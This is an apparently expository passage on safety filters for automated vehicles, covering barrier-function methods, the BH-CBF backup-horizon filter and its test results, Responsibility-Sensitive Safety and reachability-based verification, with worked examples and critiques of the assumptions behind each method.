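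Zhang, So and colleagues also proved that a single barrier of their type can certify a team of any size, provided the barrier meets its condition in every state. The trained network may not meet it, and they write that formally verifying the learned networks is difficult, if not impossible. The theorem therefore explains why a barrier trained on eight agents might work for a thousand, but does not prove that the trained network will.

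GCBF+ was trained on eight agents and had a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a test, so at 80%, one agent in five had a collision. Tests last about two simulated minutes in most environments. In less crowded tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. On hardware, six small drones exchanged places in 32 trials and never collided. An external system tracked the drones, and a laptop computed their target accelerations.

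The agents in GCBF+ do not share their planned actions. They stay apart because they all follow the same policy as in training. A competing controller was much less safe because it wrongly assumed that its neighbours would keep a constant velocity. Vehicles from two manufacturers with separately trained networks would lose the advantage of a shared policy, as the two fleets with opposite priority conventions did at the crossing.

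### Putting the stopping distance into the margin

A designer can fix the lorry example by hand by defining $h$ as the gap minus the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ is its maximum deceleration. Then $h$ reaches zero when the car is 16 m from the lorry instead of at contact, and full braking from that point keeps $h$ at zero until the car stops.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, published in June 2026, use a margin of this kind without solving a QP. They write safety as $h(s)\le0$, with the opposite sign to the convention above, and add a slack variable $\mu\ge0$ so that

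$$h(s)+\mu=0.$$

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. While the system stays on this surface, $h=-\mu$ cannot be positive. The controller keeps the part of each proposed control that moves along the surface and removes the part that would leave it. Two further terms cancel the system's own drift and correct numerical errors. These calculations require matrix arithmetic but no optimisation. A learned policy above this controller gives each agent a nearby target every few steps and handles the coordination.

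For two agents, Guo and colleagues set the braking allowance to the square of the closing speed divided by twice the agents' combined maximum deceleration. This allowance is large enough only if both vehicles brake. Two vehicles that approach head-on at 10 m/s each, and can each brake at 5 m/s², need an allowance of $20^2/(2\times10)=20$ m. If both brake, each stops after 10 m. If only one brakes, it takes two seconds and 10 m to stop, but the other would travel 20 m in that time, so they collide.

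Guo and colleagues claim a hard safety guarantee "under mild assumptions", and report "nearly perfect" safety rates for policies trained with three agents and tested with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The rates would be perfect if the guarantee's assumptions always held, so the small shortfall suggests that the simulations sometimes violated them.

Stopping distances also appear in barriers for road vehicles. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios*, tested such a shield in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a hazardous vehicle ran a red light or braked suddenly. Each connected car chooses an action, such as changing lane, braking or applying one of three throttle levels. The required gap to a car in front includes a reaction distance and the difference between the two cars'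 braking distances. For each action, the shield tries to solve a QP that covers the neighbours relevant to that action, and removes the action if the QP has no solution. If no actions remain, the car makes an emergency stop. The shield substantially raised the share of runs without collisions.

As the paper states the QP, this test can't distinguish gentle from strong throttle in the same lane. The proposed control appears only in the objective, not in the safety condition, so whether a solution exists depends on which neighbours the shield considers. A solution also shows only that some control satisfies the safety condition at the current moment.

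An earlier shield by Han and colleagues, from the same research group, also checks whether a lane change has a feasible QP. According to Xu and colleagues, its guarantee holds only if the QP is feasible at every step, the condition that failed in front of the lorry. When the QP isn't feasible, the car makes an emergency stop, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

Even a margin that includes the stopping distance covers only one neighbour at a time. A car may have to brake for the vehicle ahead and steer away from one alongside while staying off the kerb. Zhang, So and colleagues point out that there may be no control input within the car's limits that satisfies every pairwise condition at once.

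### Checking a complete stop before every step

Model predictive shielding avoids such conflicts by simulating an entire manoeuvre. Before a car acts, the program predicts what would happen if the car took the proposed action for one step and then followed a backup policy, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. The car takes the action if the predicted manoeuvre is safe and otherwise switches to the backup at once. It always has a safe manoeuvre left, because it checked that manoeuvre before the previous step. Zhang, Han and colleagues object that this guarantee needs an accurate vehicle model, which is hard to obtain.

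The Backup-Horizon CBF (BH-CBF) of Xu and colleagues combines this check with the gradual intervention of a barrier function. It applies to fleets in which every vehicle is connected and automated. Each vehicle has a planned route on a digital map. Its state is its position, heading, speed and steering angle, and its controls are acceleration and steering rate. The margins are each vehicle's distance to the edges of its lane, minus 2 cm, and its distance to every other vehicle, minus 10 cm.

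These margins use the cars' rectangular outlines. Many earlier filters treat each vehicle as a disc, which wastes space on a road. A disc that encloses a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide has a radius of 2.5 m, so the centres of two cars would have to stay at least 5 m apart even when they pass side by side. With rectangular outlines, the centres can be just over 2 m apart as the cars pass.

The backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops, while steering along the centre of its lane. This plan depends only on the car's own state and route, so a second car that knows both can compute the same manoeuvre. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h stops within 26 prediction steps, or 2.6 seconds.

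The program predicts this manoeuvre for all cars and records the smallest value that each margin takes on the way:

$$B(x_k)=\min_{t\ge1}\ h(\text{predicted state after } t \text{ steps of braking}).$$

Xu and colleagues call this the backup value. It measures how much room would be left if everybody braked now. The filter applies the usual barrier condition to $B$ instead of $h$:

$$B(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

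In front of the lorry, $B$ is roughly the gap minus the 16 m stopping distance. With $\lambda=0.2$, the filter first slows the car when $B$ is about 7 m, as before, but the gap is then 23 m. When $B$ is 5 m, braking at about 1.7 m/s² satisfies the condition. Model predictive shielding would let the car keep its speed until $B$ was almost zero and then brake at the full 6 m/s². With $\lambda=1$, BH-CBF uses the same test as model predictive shielding, but it still searches for the nearest safe control before resorting to full braking.

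A safe control always remains, for a simple reason. Suppose $B(x_k)\ge0$ for every margin. If all cars now brake, the prediction made at the next step is the rest of the current one. Its smallest margin can't be lower than the smallest margin of the whole, so

$$B(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ B(x_k)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)B(x_k).$$

Full braking therefore satisfies the condition. If the cars choose another permitted control, the condition still keeps $B$ at zero or above, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. Full braking also satisfies the conditions for all neighbours and lane edges at once, so these conditions can't conflict and the cars have a permitted control at every step (recursive feasibility).

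Finding the nearest permitted control is harder than solving a QP, because the distance between turning rectangles is not a linear function of the controls. The program solves an approximate QP and checks its answer against the exact conditions. If the check fails, it corrects the QP and tries again, up to three times, before falling back to full braking. Approximation errors can make the car brake unnecessarily, but the guarantee depends only on the final check.

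### How two cars divide one margin

The argument so far assumes one controller for the whole fleet. Xu and colleagues let each car compute its own control by splitting the margin between each pair of cars into two parts, one for each car.

Giving each car half of the permitted loss of distance is an obvious approach, but it can fail when both cars depart from their predicted braking. Each car checks only that its own plan, combined with the other car's predicted braking, uses no more than half of the permitted loss. Suppose two points should end up 3 m apart, but each ends up 1 m closer to the other and 2 m to the same side. If only one point did this, its sideways movement would offset most of the approach, and the distance would be 2.83 m, a loss of 17 cm. When both do it, the sideways gap disappears and the distance is 1 m.

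BH-CBF removes this error by fixing the direction of measurement in advance. For each future step $t$, both cars compute the two predicted braking positions, the distance $d_t$ between them and the direction of the shortest line that joins them. Each then limits how far it may move towards the other along that direction. In the example, both points would have used 1 m, and the calculation would show correctly that at least 1 m remained. The total that the two cars may use at step $t$ is

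$$\eta_t=d_t-0.1\text{ m}-(1-\lambda)B.$$

If the braking positions are 3.1 m apart at their closest, then $B=3$ m. With $\lambda=0.5$, the cars may together use 1.5 m at that point and 3.5 m at a step where the predicted positions are 5.1 m apart.

The shares can be any two nonnegative numbers that add to 1. Xu and colleagues give the larger share to the car that has the other one ahead of it. If one car follows another with 13.8 m between their centres, the rule gives the rear car 80% and the front car 20%. At the closest point, the rear car could use 1.2 m of the 1.5 m and the front car 0.3 m. An equal split would give half the margin to the front car, which is driving away and doesn't need it.

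Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step and needs no information about the controls other cars are about to choose. Because the permitted joint controls form a product set, the filter rejects some safe combinations, as the separate rules did at the crossing. For example, it rejects one in which the rear car uses 1.4 m and the front car uses none.

### Sixty runs with unsafe policies

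Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a roundabout and a junction without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany. They took ten policies from an early stage of training, which drove fast and crashed often, and ran each policy three times on each map for one simulated minute. The roundabout had 16 vehicles and the junction 12. The collision rates count a crash between two vehicles twice and contact with a lane boundary once. A fallback is one vehicle switching to the braking manoeuvre for one step of 0.1 seconds, and an agent-step is one step by one vehicle.

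| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Computation per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step, simplified lane edges | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| One-step, same margins as BH-CBF | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 |
| One-step, cars as discs | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 | 7.1 |
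| One-step, smoothed distance | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| One-step, distance by optimisation | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 |
| Braking prediction of fixed length, half split | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 |
| BH-CBF with half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 |
| BH-CBF, centralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 |
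| BH-CBF with rounded car outlines | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 | 9.0 |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 |

Every filter with a one-step condition had collisions, and each collision followed a step in which the QP had no solution. A poor choice of $\lambda$ is unlikely to explain this, because Xu and colleagues had tuned $\lambda$ for each filter. The filter that differed from BH-CBF only in looking one step ahead had 0.61 collisions per kilometre. Rounded car outlines caused no collisions as long as the filter predicted a full stop. The length of the prediction therefore matters for safety in these tests, and exact geometry mainly reduces unnecessary braking.

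The two filters with a half split also had no collisions, but in a total of 18 runs the cars reached states from which the predicted braking would have violated a margin, by up to 1.21 m. The cars did not crash because they never needed the emergency stop that would have failed. Such runs count as safe in a table of collisions, although the filter had lost its guarantee.

Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee in every run and let almost as many vehicles through as BH-CBF. But it made a car brake fully about once every 1.5 seconds on average, compared with once every 30 seconds with BH-CBF. The benefit of intervening gradually is therefore a smoother ride rather than fewer collisions or better flow.

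Since Xu and colleagues implemented and tuned all the filters themselves, another team might get better results from the competing ones. The absence of collisions under BH-CBF is mainly a check that the program matches the proof, because the simulator moves the cars using the same equations as the proof.

The decentralised filter is fast enough for a large fleet. As the number of vehicles on the roundabout rose from 2 to 50, its mean computation time per step rose from 3.3 to 8.0 ms, and 95% of steps took less than 14 ms. The time levels off because cars in dense traffic drive slowly and can reach few others before they stop. With 30 to 50 vehicles, even the busiest car had 9 to 12 neighbours. With 20 or more vehicles, the centralised version exceeded the 100 ms available. The decentralised times apply if each car has its own processor, and they exclude the time needed to send messages.

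### What the policies learn with and without a filter

The filter guarantees safety for any policy, but a well-trained policy may not need it. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, had already turned the barrier condition into a training reward that penalises a car by the amount its action violates the condition. At a four-way junction, this reward did better than two hand-designed ones. The BH-CBF study compared a one-step reward of this kind with one based on the braking prediction and with a common rule that penalises a short time to collision. The researchers trained ten policies with each reward and ran them without a filter.

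| Training reward | Collisions per km on the training map | Collisions per km on the other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier condition | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Braking prediction | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Policies that learned from the braking prediction had one collision every 20 km on the map they had trained on and one every 1.7 km on the other map. Both maps show ordinary German roads, about 12 km apart, so the change would be small for a human driver. The policies' training did not make them safe on the other map, where the filter was necessary to prevent collisions.

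The filter can also protect the cars while they learn a new map. Xu and colleagues continued training the ten unsafe policies with the filter on, and deducted reward whenever it changed a control. Without the deduction, a policy could come to rely on the filter and keep proposing dangerous actions. There were no collisions during this training. Afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre with the filter off, down from 0.89. With it on, the filter changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%. Policies trained without a filter, using the reward based on time to collision, had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training and 0.59 afterwards.

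### A recorded roundabout with every driver replaced

For the last test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of real traffic on the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans, in which 1,264 vehicles drove 115 km in total. They replaced every vehicle with a simulated one of the same size, which entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the same route under a trained policy and the BH-CBF filter. The test therefore compares an all-automated roundabout with an all-human one.

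| | Human drivers | Policies with BH-CBF |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Time to arrival at which half enter first | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Median jerk (root mean square) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The simulated vehicles had no collisions, and all of them reached their destinations. Their median travel time was 14% shorter, and they saved nearly all of that time before entering the roundabout, because they accepted smaller gaps in traffic (third row of the table). When a car already on the roundabout is 3.89 seconds from the point where the paths meet, about half of human drivers enter ahead of it. The automated cars were equally likely to enter when that car was 1.39 seconds away.

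Part of this gain comes from communication, since an entering car receives the other car's route and does not have to predict whether it will leave at the next exit. Another part comes from ignoring priority, since the filter omits the right-of-way rules that people follow and allows any entry after which all cars can still stop. In one scene, a car enters so close to a circulating car that the circulating car has to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The delay is small compared with the 5.4 seconds that the human driver waited in the same situation. However, the manoeuvre is safe only because the circulating car runs the same filter and will brake.

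Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was almost four times as high as for the human drivers, enough for passengers to notice, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised it. The automated vehicles also passed closer to one another than the human-driven ones did, which makes good use of the road if the model is exact but leaves less room for error if it isn't.

### What the proof assumes about the road

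The theorem rules out collisions between vehicles and with lane boundaries under three assumptions, and the simulations satisfied all of them by construction.

The cars must move exactly as the model predicts, with no skidding, no delay in the brakes and a known braking power. On a wet road where the tyres allowed braking at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, a car at 50 km/h would need 24 m to stop rather than 16 m. A clearance of 10 cm is too small to cover that 8 m error. The designer could assume weaker brakes, but the cars would then need longer gaps on dry roads too, and would lose some of the time they had saved.

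Even within the model, the guarantee covers only the sampling instants, ten per second. Two cars crossing at right angles at 50 km/h can satisfy the margins at two consecutive instants and still collide between them. Suppose that at the first instant the rear of one car is still 1.2 m inside the path of the other, whose front is 10 cm short of the first car's side. By the next instant the first car has cleared the path by 19 cm, but halfway through the step the two cars overlap. A shorter time step or a larger clearance would prevent this collision, but the published proof does not rule it out.

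The cars must also start in a state from which they can all stop safely, and every vehicle that joins later must preserve this property. The simulator added new vehicles only where they did so. In the replay, vehicles entered as the human drivers had, and the property still held throughout, which is encouraging evidence for ordinary traffic on that roundabout. The property would fail if a car pulled out of a driveway 10 m in front of another travelling at 50 km/h. The filter could then brake but could not guarantee avoiding a collision.

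The third assumption is that all vehicles cooperate and communicate reliably without delay. Each car must apply a control that its own filter permits, use the same $\lambda$ and report its state and route truthfully. If one driver does not brake when the prediction requires it, the safety argument can fail for everyone nearby. Delay matters because two cars divide a margin correctly only if they calculate it from the same data. If a message is one step old, a car at 50 km/h is 1.39 m from its reported position, almost 14 times the clearance.

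The recordings used for the comparison exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Xu and colleagues leave these road users, mixed traffic and laboratory tests to future work. BH-CBF is supported by a proof and by simulations on real road maps, but it has no published test on hardware.

### Why stopped cars count as safe and may never move again

BH-CBF only has to look ahead until every car has stopped, because in the model, stationary cars that aren't touching will never touch. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out some other set of states in which the cars can stay safe indefinitely, as earlier backup methods required.

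This reasoning assumes that nothing else on the road is moving. A car stopped in a motorway lane satisfies every condition of the theorem, but a lorry driver outside the system can still hit it from behind. A stopped car may also block an ambulance, and driverless fleets have obstructed traffic by stopping. Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single car on an empty street, but it is less convincing as a definition of safety for a whole fleet.

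Another problem is that the theorem, like a shield's guarantee, does not require progress. Cars can end up in a deadlock, where each waits for another and none can move.

The northbound and eastbound cars at the crossing could deadlock under BH-CBF. Suppose each stops with its front corner 7 cm short of the other's path. The corners are then 10 cm apart, the smallest distance allowed. If either car drove straight on, it would pass within 7 cm of the other, so the filter blocks that move. Neither can back away, because speeds in the model can't be negative. Both cars are safe, and they can brake fully at every later step.

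Experiments with other barrier methods show that this problem occurs in practice. In the GCBF+ tests, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Zhang, So and colleagues attribute this to deadlocks that the simple underlying goal-seeking controller could not resolve. A hand-designed barrier that accounted for limited acceleration and used full braking as a fallback kept nearly 100% of agents safe, but few reached their goals. With a reinforcement-learning method that rewarded reaching the goal, almost every agent did so, but many more agents collided.

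BH-CBF leaves progress to the learned policy, whose training included a penalty for deadlocks. In the reported tests, filtered cars got through the two maps faster than unfiltered ones because they no longer crashed, and every vehicle in the replay reached its destination. With up to 50 vehicles on the roundabout, the average speed under the decentralised filter was at most 5% lower than under the centralised one. However, these results come from only two maps, and the theorem does not guarantee progress. The filter prevents collisions even when the policy is bad, but it has no way to get two cars moving again if the policy leads them nose to nose at a crossing.

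## Drivers and pedestrians outside the system

BH-CBF no longer rules out collisions if a person drives the eastbound car at the crossing, because her car runs no filter and broadcasts no route. Any guarantee then depends on what the northbound car's designer assumes about how she will drive. A broader assumption covers more of what she might do but leaves the automated car less room to move.

### Why a car that assumes the worst cannot move

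The broadest assumption is that other people may do anything physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and argue that such safety is impossible in ordinary traffic. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars on all sides, and if one of them swerves into it, it may have no way to avoid the collision.

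The space that other drivers cannot reach shrinks quickly. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that other vehicles can accelerate by at most 8 m/s². At that limit, a car can be 4 m from its constant-velocity position after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. A lane is about 3.5 m wide, so an oncoming driver could be in the automated car's lane within a second. If the automated car had to rule this out, it could never pass oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. Stopping wouldn't help, since the oncoming driver could still hit it.

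Roboticists call a closely related failure the freezing robot problem, which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. In a dense crowd, a robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or takes a detour, even though a usable path typically exists. One cause is uncertainty about where people will move, because the areas they might occupy can grow until they cover the room. But Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect prediction of each individual would not solve the problem. If four people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go round them even though they would have stepped aside. In one run in a university cafeteria, a robot whose planner didn't account for people making room hit a wall while trying to avoid them.

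Trautman's remedy was to model the paths of the robot and the people around it with a joint probability distribution in which they all make room for one another. The robot takes its own path from that distribution. He tested several planners in 488 runs in the cafeteria at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

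This is good evidence that a machine can coordinate with people it never trained with. But the planner relies on people probably stepping aside, which is riskier for a car at 50 km/h than for a slow robot. The small entry gaps that filtered policies accepted on the Aachen roundabout would carry the same risk if the circulating car had a human driver, who might not brake.

### Prediction from data and what it misses

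A designer can narrow the assumption by learning from recordings what people usually do. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the prediction is in unusual cases. If a learned model predicts a region for each road user, and people stay inside their regions in 99.9% of encounters, a car that meets 200 road users an hour will meet one who leaves the predicted region every five hours on average. These exceptions are likely to include the most dangerous cases, such as drunk or distracted drivers who rarely appear in the recordings.

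People also react to the automated car, so recordings made around one policy may be misleading about another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this argument about simulators, which can accurately reproduce one policy's accident rate but be wrong about another's if the second policy occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

### Merging among simulated drivers

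Experiments with MARL in mixed traffic often use programs in place of people. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, trained cars to merge from a slip road in a modified version of the highway-env simulator. Two standard models controlled the "human" cars: the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and MOBIL, which changes lanes when this is safe and lets the car accelerate more. The simulator added 5% random noise to these cars' acceleration and steering.

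All learning cars share one policy, which chooses every 0.2 seconds whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. A safety supervisor checks the chosen actions one car at a time, in order of priority. Priority is higher for cars on the slip road, especially near its end, and for cars close to the vehicle in front. For the highest-priority car, the supervisor predicts several steps ahead, using IDM and MOBIL for the human-driven cars and assuming that the other learning cars repeat their last actions. If it predicts a collision, it replaces the action with the one that keeps the largest minimum distance. It then treats that car's plan as fixed and moves on to the next car.

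This order settles who goes first, which the two cars at the crossing could not do independently. It also greatly reduces computation, because the supervisor checks at most 30 individual actions instead of the 15,625 joint actions possible for six cars with five actions each. Chen and colleagues suggest that a roadside station could do this checking by observing the human-driven cars and exchanging messages with the automated ones. The system would therefore depend on a central component during driving, even though each car has its own policy.

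The table shows collision rates after training for different prediction lengths. For comparison, it also includes model predictive control, a conventional method that plans with an explicit model.

| Traffic | Learning cars / simulated human drivers | No supervisor | 3 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 14 steps | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1–3 / 1–3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
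| Medium | 2–4 / 2–4 | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Dense | 4–6 / 3–5 | 16% | 14% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 40% |

If the supervisor predicts too few steps ahead, it detects some conflicts only when no safe action remains, but if it predicts too many, the random noise accumulates and makes the prediction unreliable. When it predicted eight steps ahead, the cars had no collisions and drove slightly faster in dense traffic than without the supervisor. The tests covered three random seeds with 30 episodes each. If that means 90 episodes per traffic level, zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. There is no proof that a safe action always exists.

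A larger concern is that the supervisor predicts the human-driven cars with the same models that move them in the simulator. If a simulated driver brakes at 3 m/s², an error of 5% shifts the car's position by about 8 cm in the first second and 30 cm in two. A real driver who failed to notice the merging car and kept her speed would be 6 m from the predicted position after two seconds. Chen and colleagues also assume that human drivers never collide with one another, and acknowledge that MOBIL doesn't know where the slip road ends, so some "human" cars wait there unexpectedly. They attribute the collisions under model predictive control partly to differences between its model and the simulator. That suggests how much a supervisor could lose when its model of people is wrong. (Teng and colleagues tested CARGO with the same kind of simulated drivers.)

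### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Traffic law suggests a middle way between preparing for any behavior by other road users and relying on a forecast of it. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, but they may assume that others will behave reasonably too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, turned one interpretation of this duty into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It covers rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. It also requires a car to avoid an accident that somebody else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another.

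For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}\Big\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{own}}$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{lead}}$.

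Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it could accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels up to 10.4 m before braking, by which time it could be moving at 21.5 m/s and need another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be about 43 m, or just over two seconds of driving.

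When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the "proper response". It can keep driving within the acceleration limit for the response time, but must then brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{own}}$ until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the formula makes that gap large enough for the required braking to prevent a collision until the danger ends or the car stops.

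A car can work out this response for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. The limits don't conflict because the response is always to brake, either along the lane or sideways. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Right of way supplies the missing convention at the crossing. If the eastbound car has to give way, it must be able to stop before the crossing. At 50 km/h, with the same parameters, it must start its response about 37 m away. The northbound car can drive on normally. If the eastbound car fails to brake, the northbound car must still try to avoid it, because right of way is "given, not taken".

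RSS lets a car without priority join a road if the car with priority can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule that a careful car should never make anyone else slow down. Under that rule, a car could change lanes only into a gap large enough that nobody had to react, and it would block traffic in most societies.

### Not causing a crash and not being in one

RSS rules out collisions if every road user responds properly and stays within the assumed limits. If only the automated car does so, RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, but others can still hit it. For example, a driver who approaches a queue too fast can run into the back of an automated car that has followed every rule.

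The difference is more troubling for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when a car is too close to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting her. This allows cars to pass people on a pavement at normal speed, as human drivers do.

On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the model assumes that a standing pedestrian may move a little. In the 2017 paper's example, she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, so she moves 50 cm. A car must be able to stop outside that radius. But the calculation assumes that she stops after one second. If she instead keeps walking at the 1 m/s she has reached, she leaves the 50 cm circle after three-quarters of a second.

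No car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, but engineers can check a guarantee about the car's own behaviour. Passengers may reasonably care more about being in a crash than about who caused it, and such a guarantee could still prevent many crashes. If automated cars would otherwise cause half of their collisions with human drivers, perfect compliance would prevent that half, and evasive manoeuvres would prevent some of the rest.

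### Objections to the model

The guarantee depends on numbers that the car often can't know. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter, and the rear car in the example above could hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming stronger braking would prevent this but lengthen every gap. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, find that allowing for the worst variation in vehicles, roads and weather may greatly restrict how a car can drive, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed. For example, if poor tyres reduced the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the front car could still brake at 8, the required gap would grow from 43 to 62 m. In dense traffic, other drivers would probably move into such a gap, and the car would have to drop back.

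Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. Regulators seem the right people to decide, since the choice trades safety against traffic flow. But the driver in front can still brake harder than the regulations assume.

Another objection, raised in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that the original RSS proposal uses the mathematics of motion but does not express its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of this objection with a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along a lane, though the proof does not cover sideways movement. It also extends the proof to executable code and uses monitors to detect when simulated cars depart from the model.

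Delayed information can also make blame ambiguous. Under RSS, blame depends on what each car did after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that, with delays, two cars may calculate different times for that moment. It still proves that a car following a version of the policy that accounts for delays is not responsible for an accident.

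A driver who did the right thing may also be to blame under RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a vehicle can be held responsible for a collision even if it departed from the proper response in a way that benefits other road users. Suppose a car swerves to avoid a child and scrapes a car in the next lane. RSS requires evasive manoeuvres only if they respect the limits for all other road users, so the swerving car would be to blame for the scrape, though many people would think the driver had chosen well. This is a serious problem if courts use the model to assign blame, but a smaller one if engineers use it as a minimum standard for ordinary driving.

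### Checking every legal movement

RSS gives a formula for each type of encounter. Matthias Althoff and his colleagues instead have the car compute, as it drives, every place that other road users could reach. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrates this approach in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

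In the framework by Pek and colleagues, the program first uses each nearby road user's reachable set to compute the area they could occupy during successive short intervals, allowing for measurement errors. To keep these areas small, it assumes that road users behave legally, so a driver won't reverse along a lane, enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic or accelerate beyond a set speed. If someone breaks one of these rules, the program drops that assumption for that person only.

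The program then takes the first part of the route that the car's ordinary planner proposes and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or moving onto the hard shoulder. It checks that the car's area, allowing for steering errors, never overlaps anyone else's. If the check fails, the car carries out the last fail-safe manoeuvre that passed, as in model predictive shielding.

Unlike BH-CBF, Pek and colleagues' method doesn't require other vehicles to broadcast anything or run the same software. The ordinary planner can be a learned policy. The method verifies only a short part of each route because, over a long period, the areas other road users could occupy can grow until they block the whole road, as in the freezing robot problem.

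In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) present a later version that aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. They tested it on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its ordinary planner ignored all other road users. This is a demanding test of the safety layer, although the recorded road users couldn't react to the car.

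Dropping an assumption after someone breaks a rule helps with the next plan but may come too late for the current one. If an oncoming driver crosses the centre line, the program from then on includes the automated car's lane in the area she could occupy. But it checked the stored fail-safe manoeuvre on the assumption that she would stay on her side, so the guarantee no longer covers that manoeuvre.

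The assumed limits also matter for pedestrians. In their examples, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², while the RSS example uses a limit of 2 m/s². A pedestrian accelerating from rest covers 1.2 m in two seconds at the lower limit and 4 m at the higher one. A child running into the road could easily exceed the lower limit.

### Cars from different makers

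RSS and legal safety could help cars from different makers drive together, because the cars would need the same rules but not the same training. But the makers would also have to use compatible parameter values for the proofs to apply to all the cars.

Suppose maker A assumes that no car ahead will brake harder than 6 m/s², but maker B's cars can brake at 8 m/s². With the other values from the earlier example, A's car follows at 35 m instead of 43 m, and can hit B's car at about 29 km/h if B's car brakes fully. Each car would have obeyed its own maker's version of RSS, so A could blame B's car for braking too hard and B could blame A's car for following too closely.

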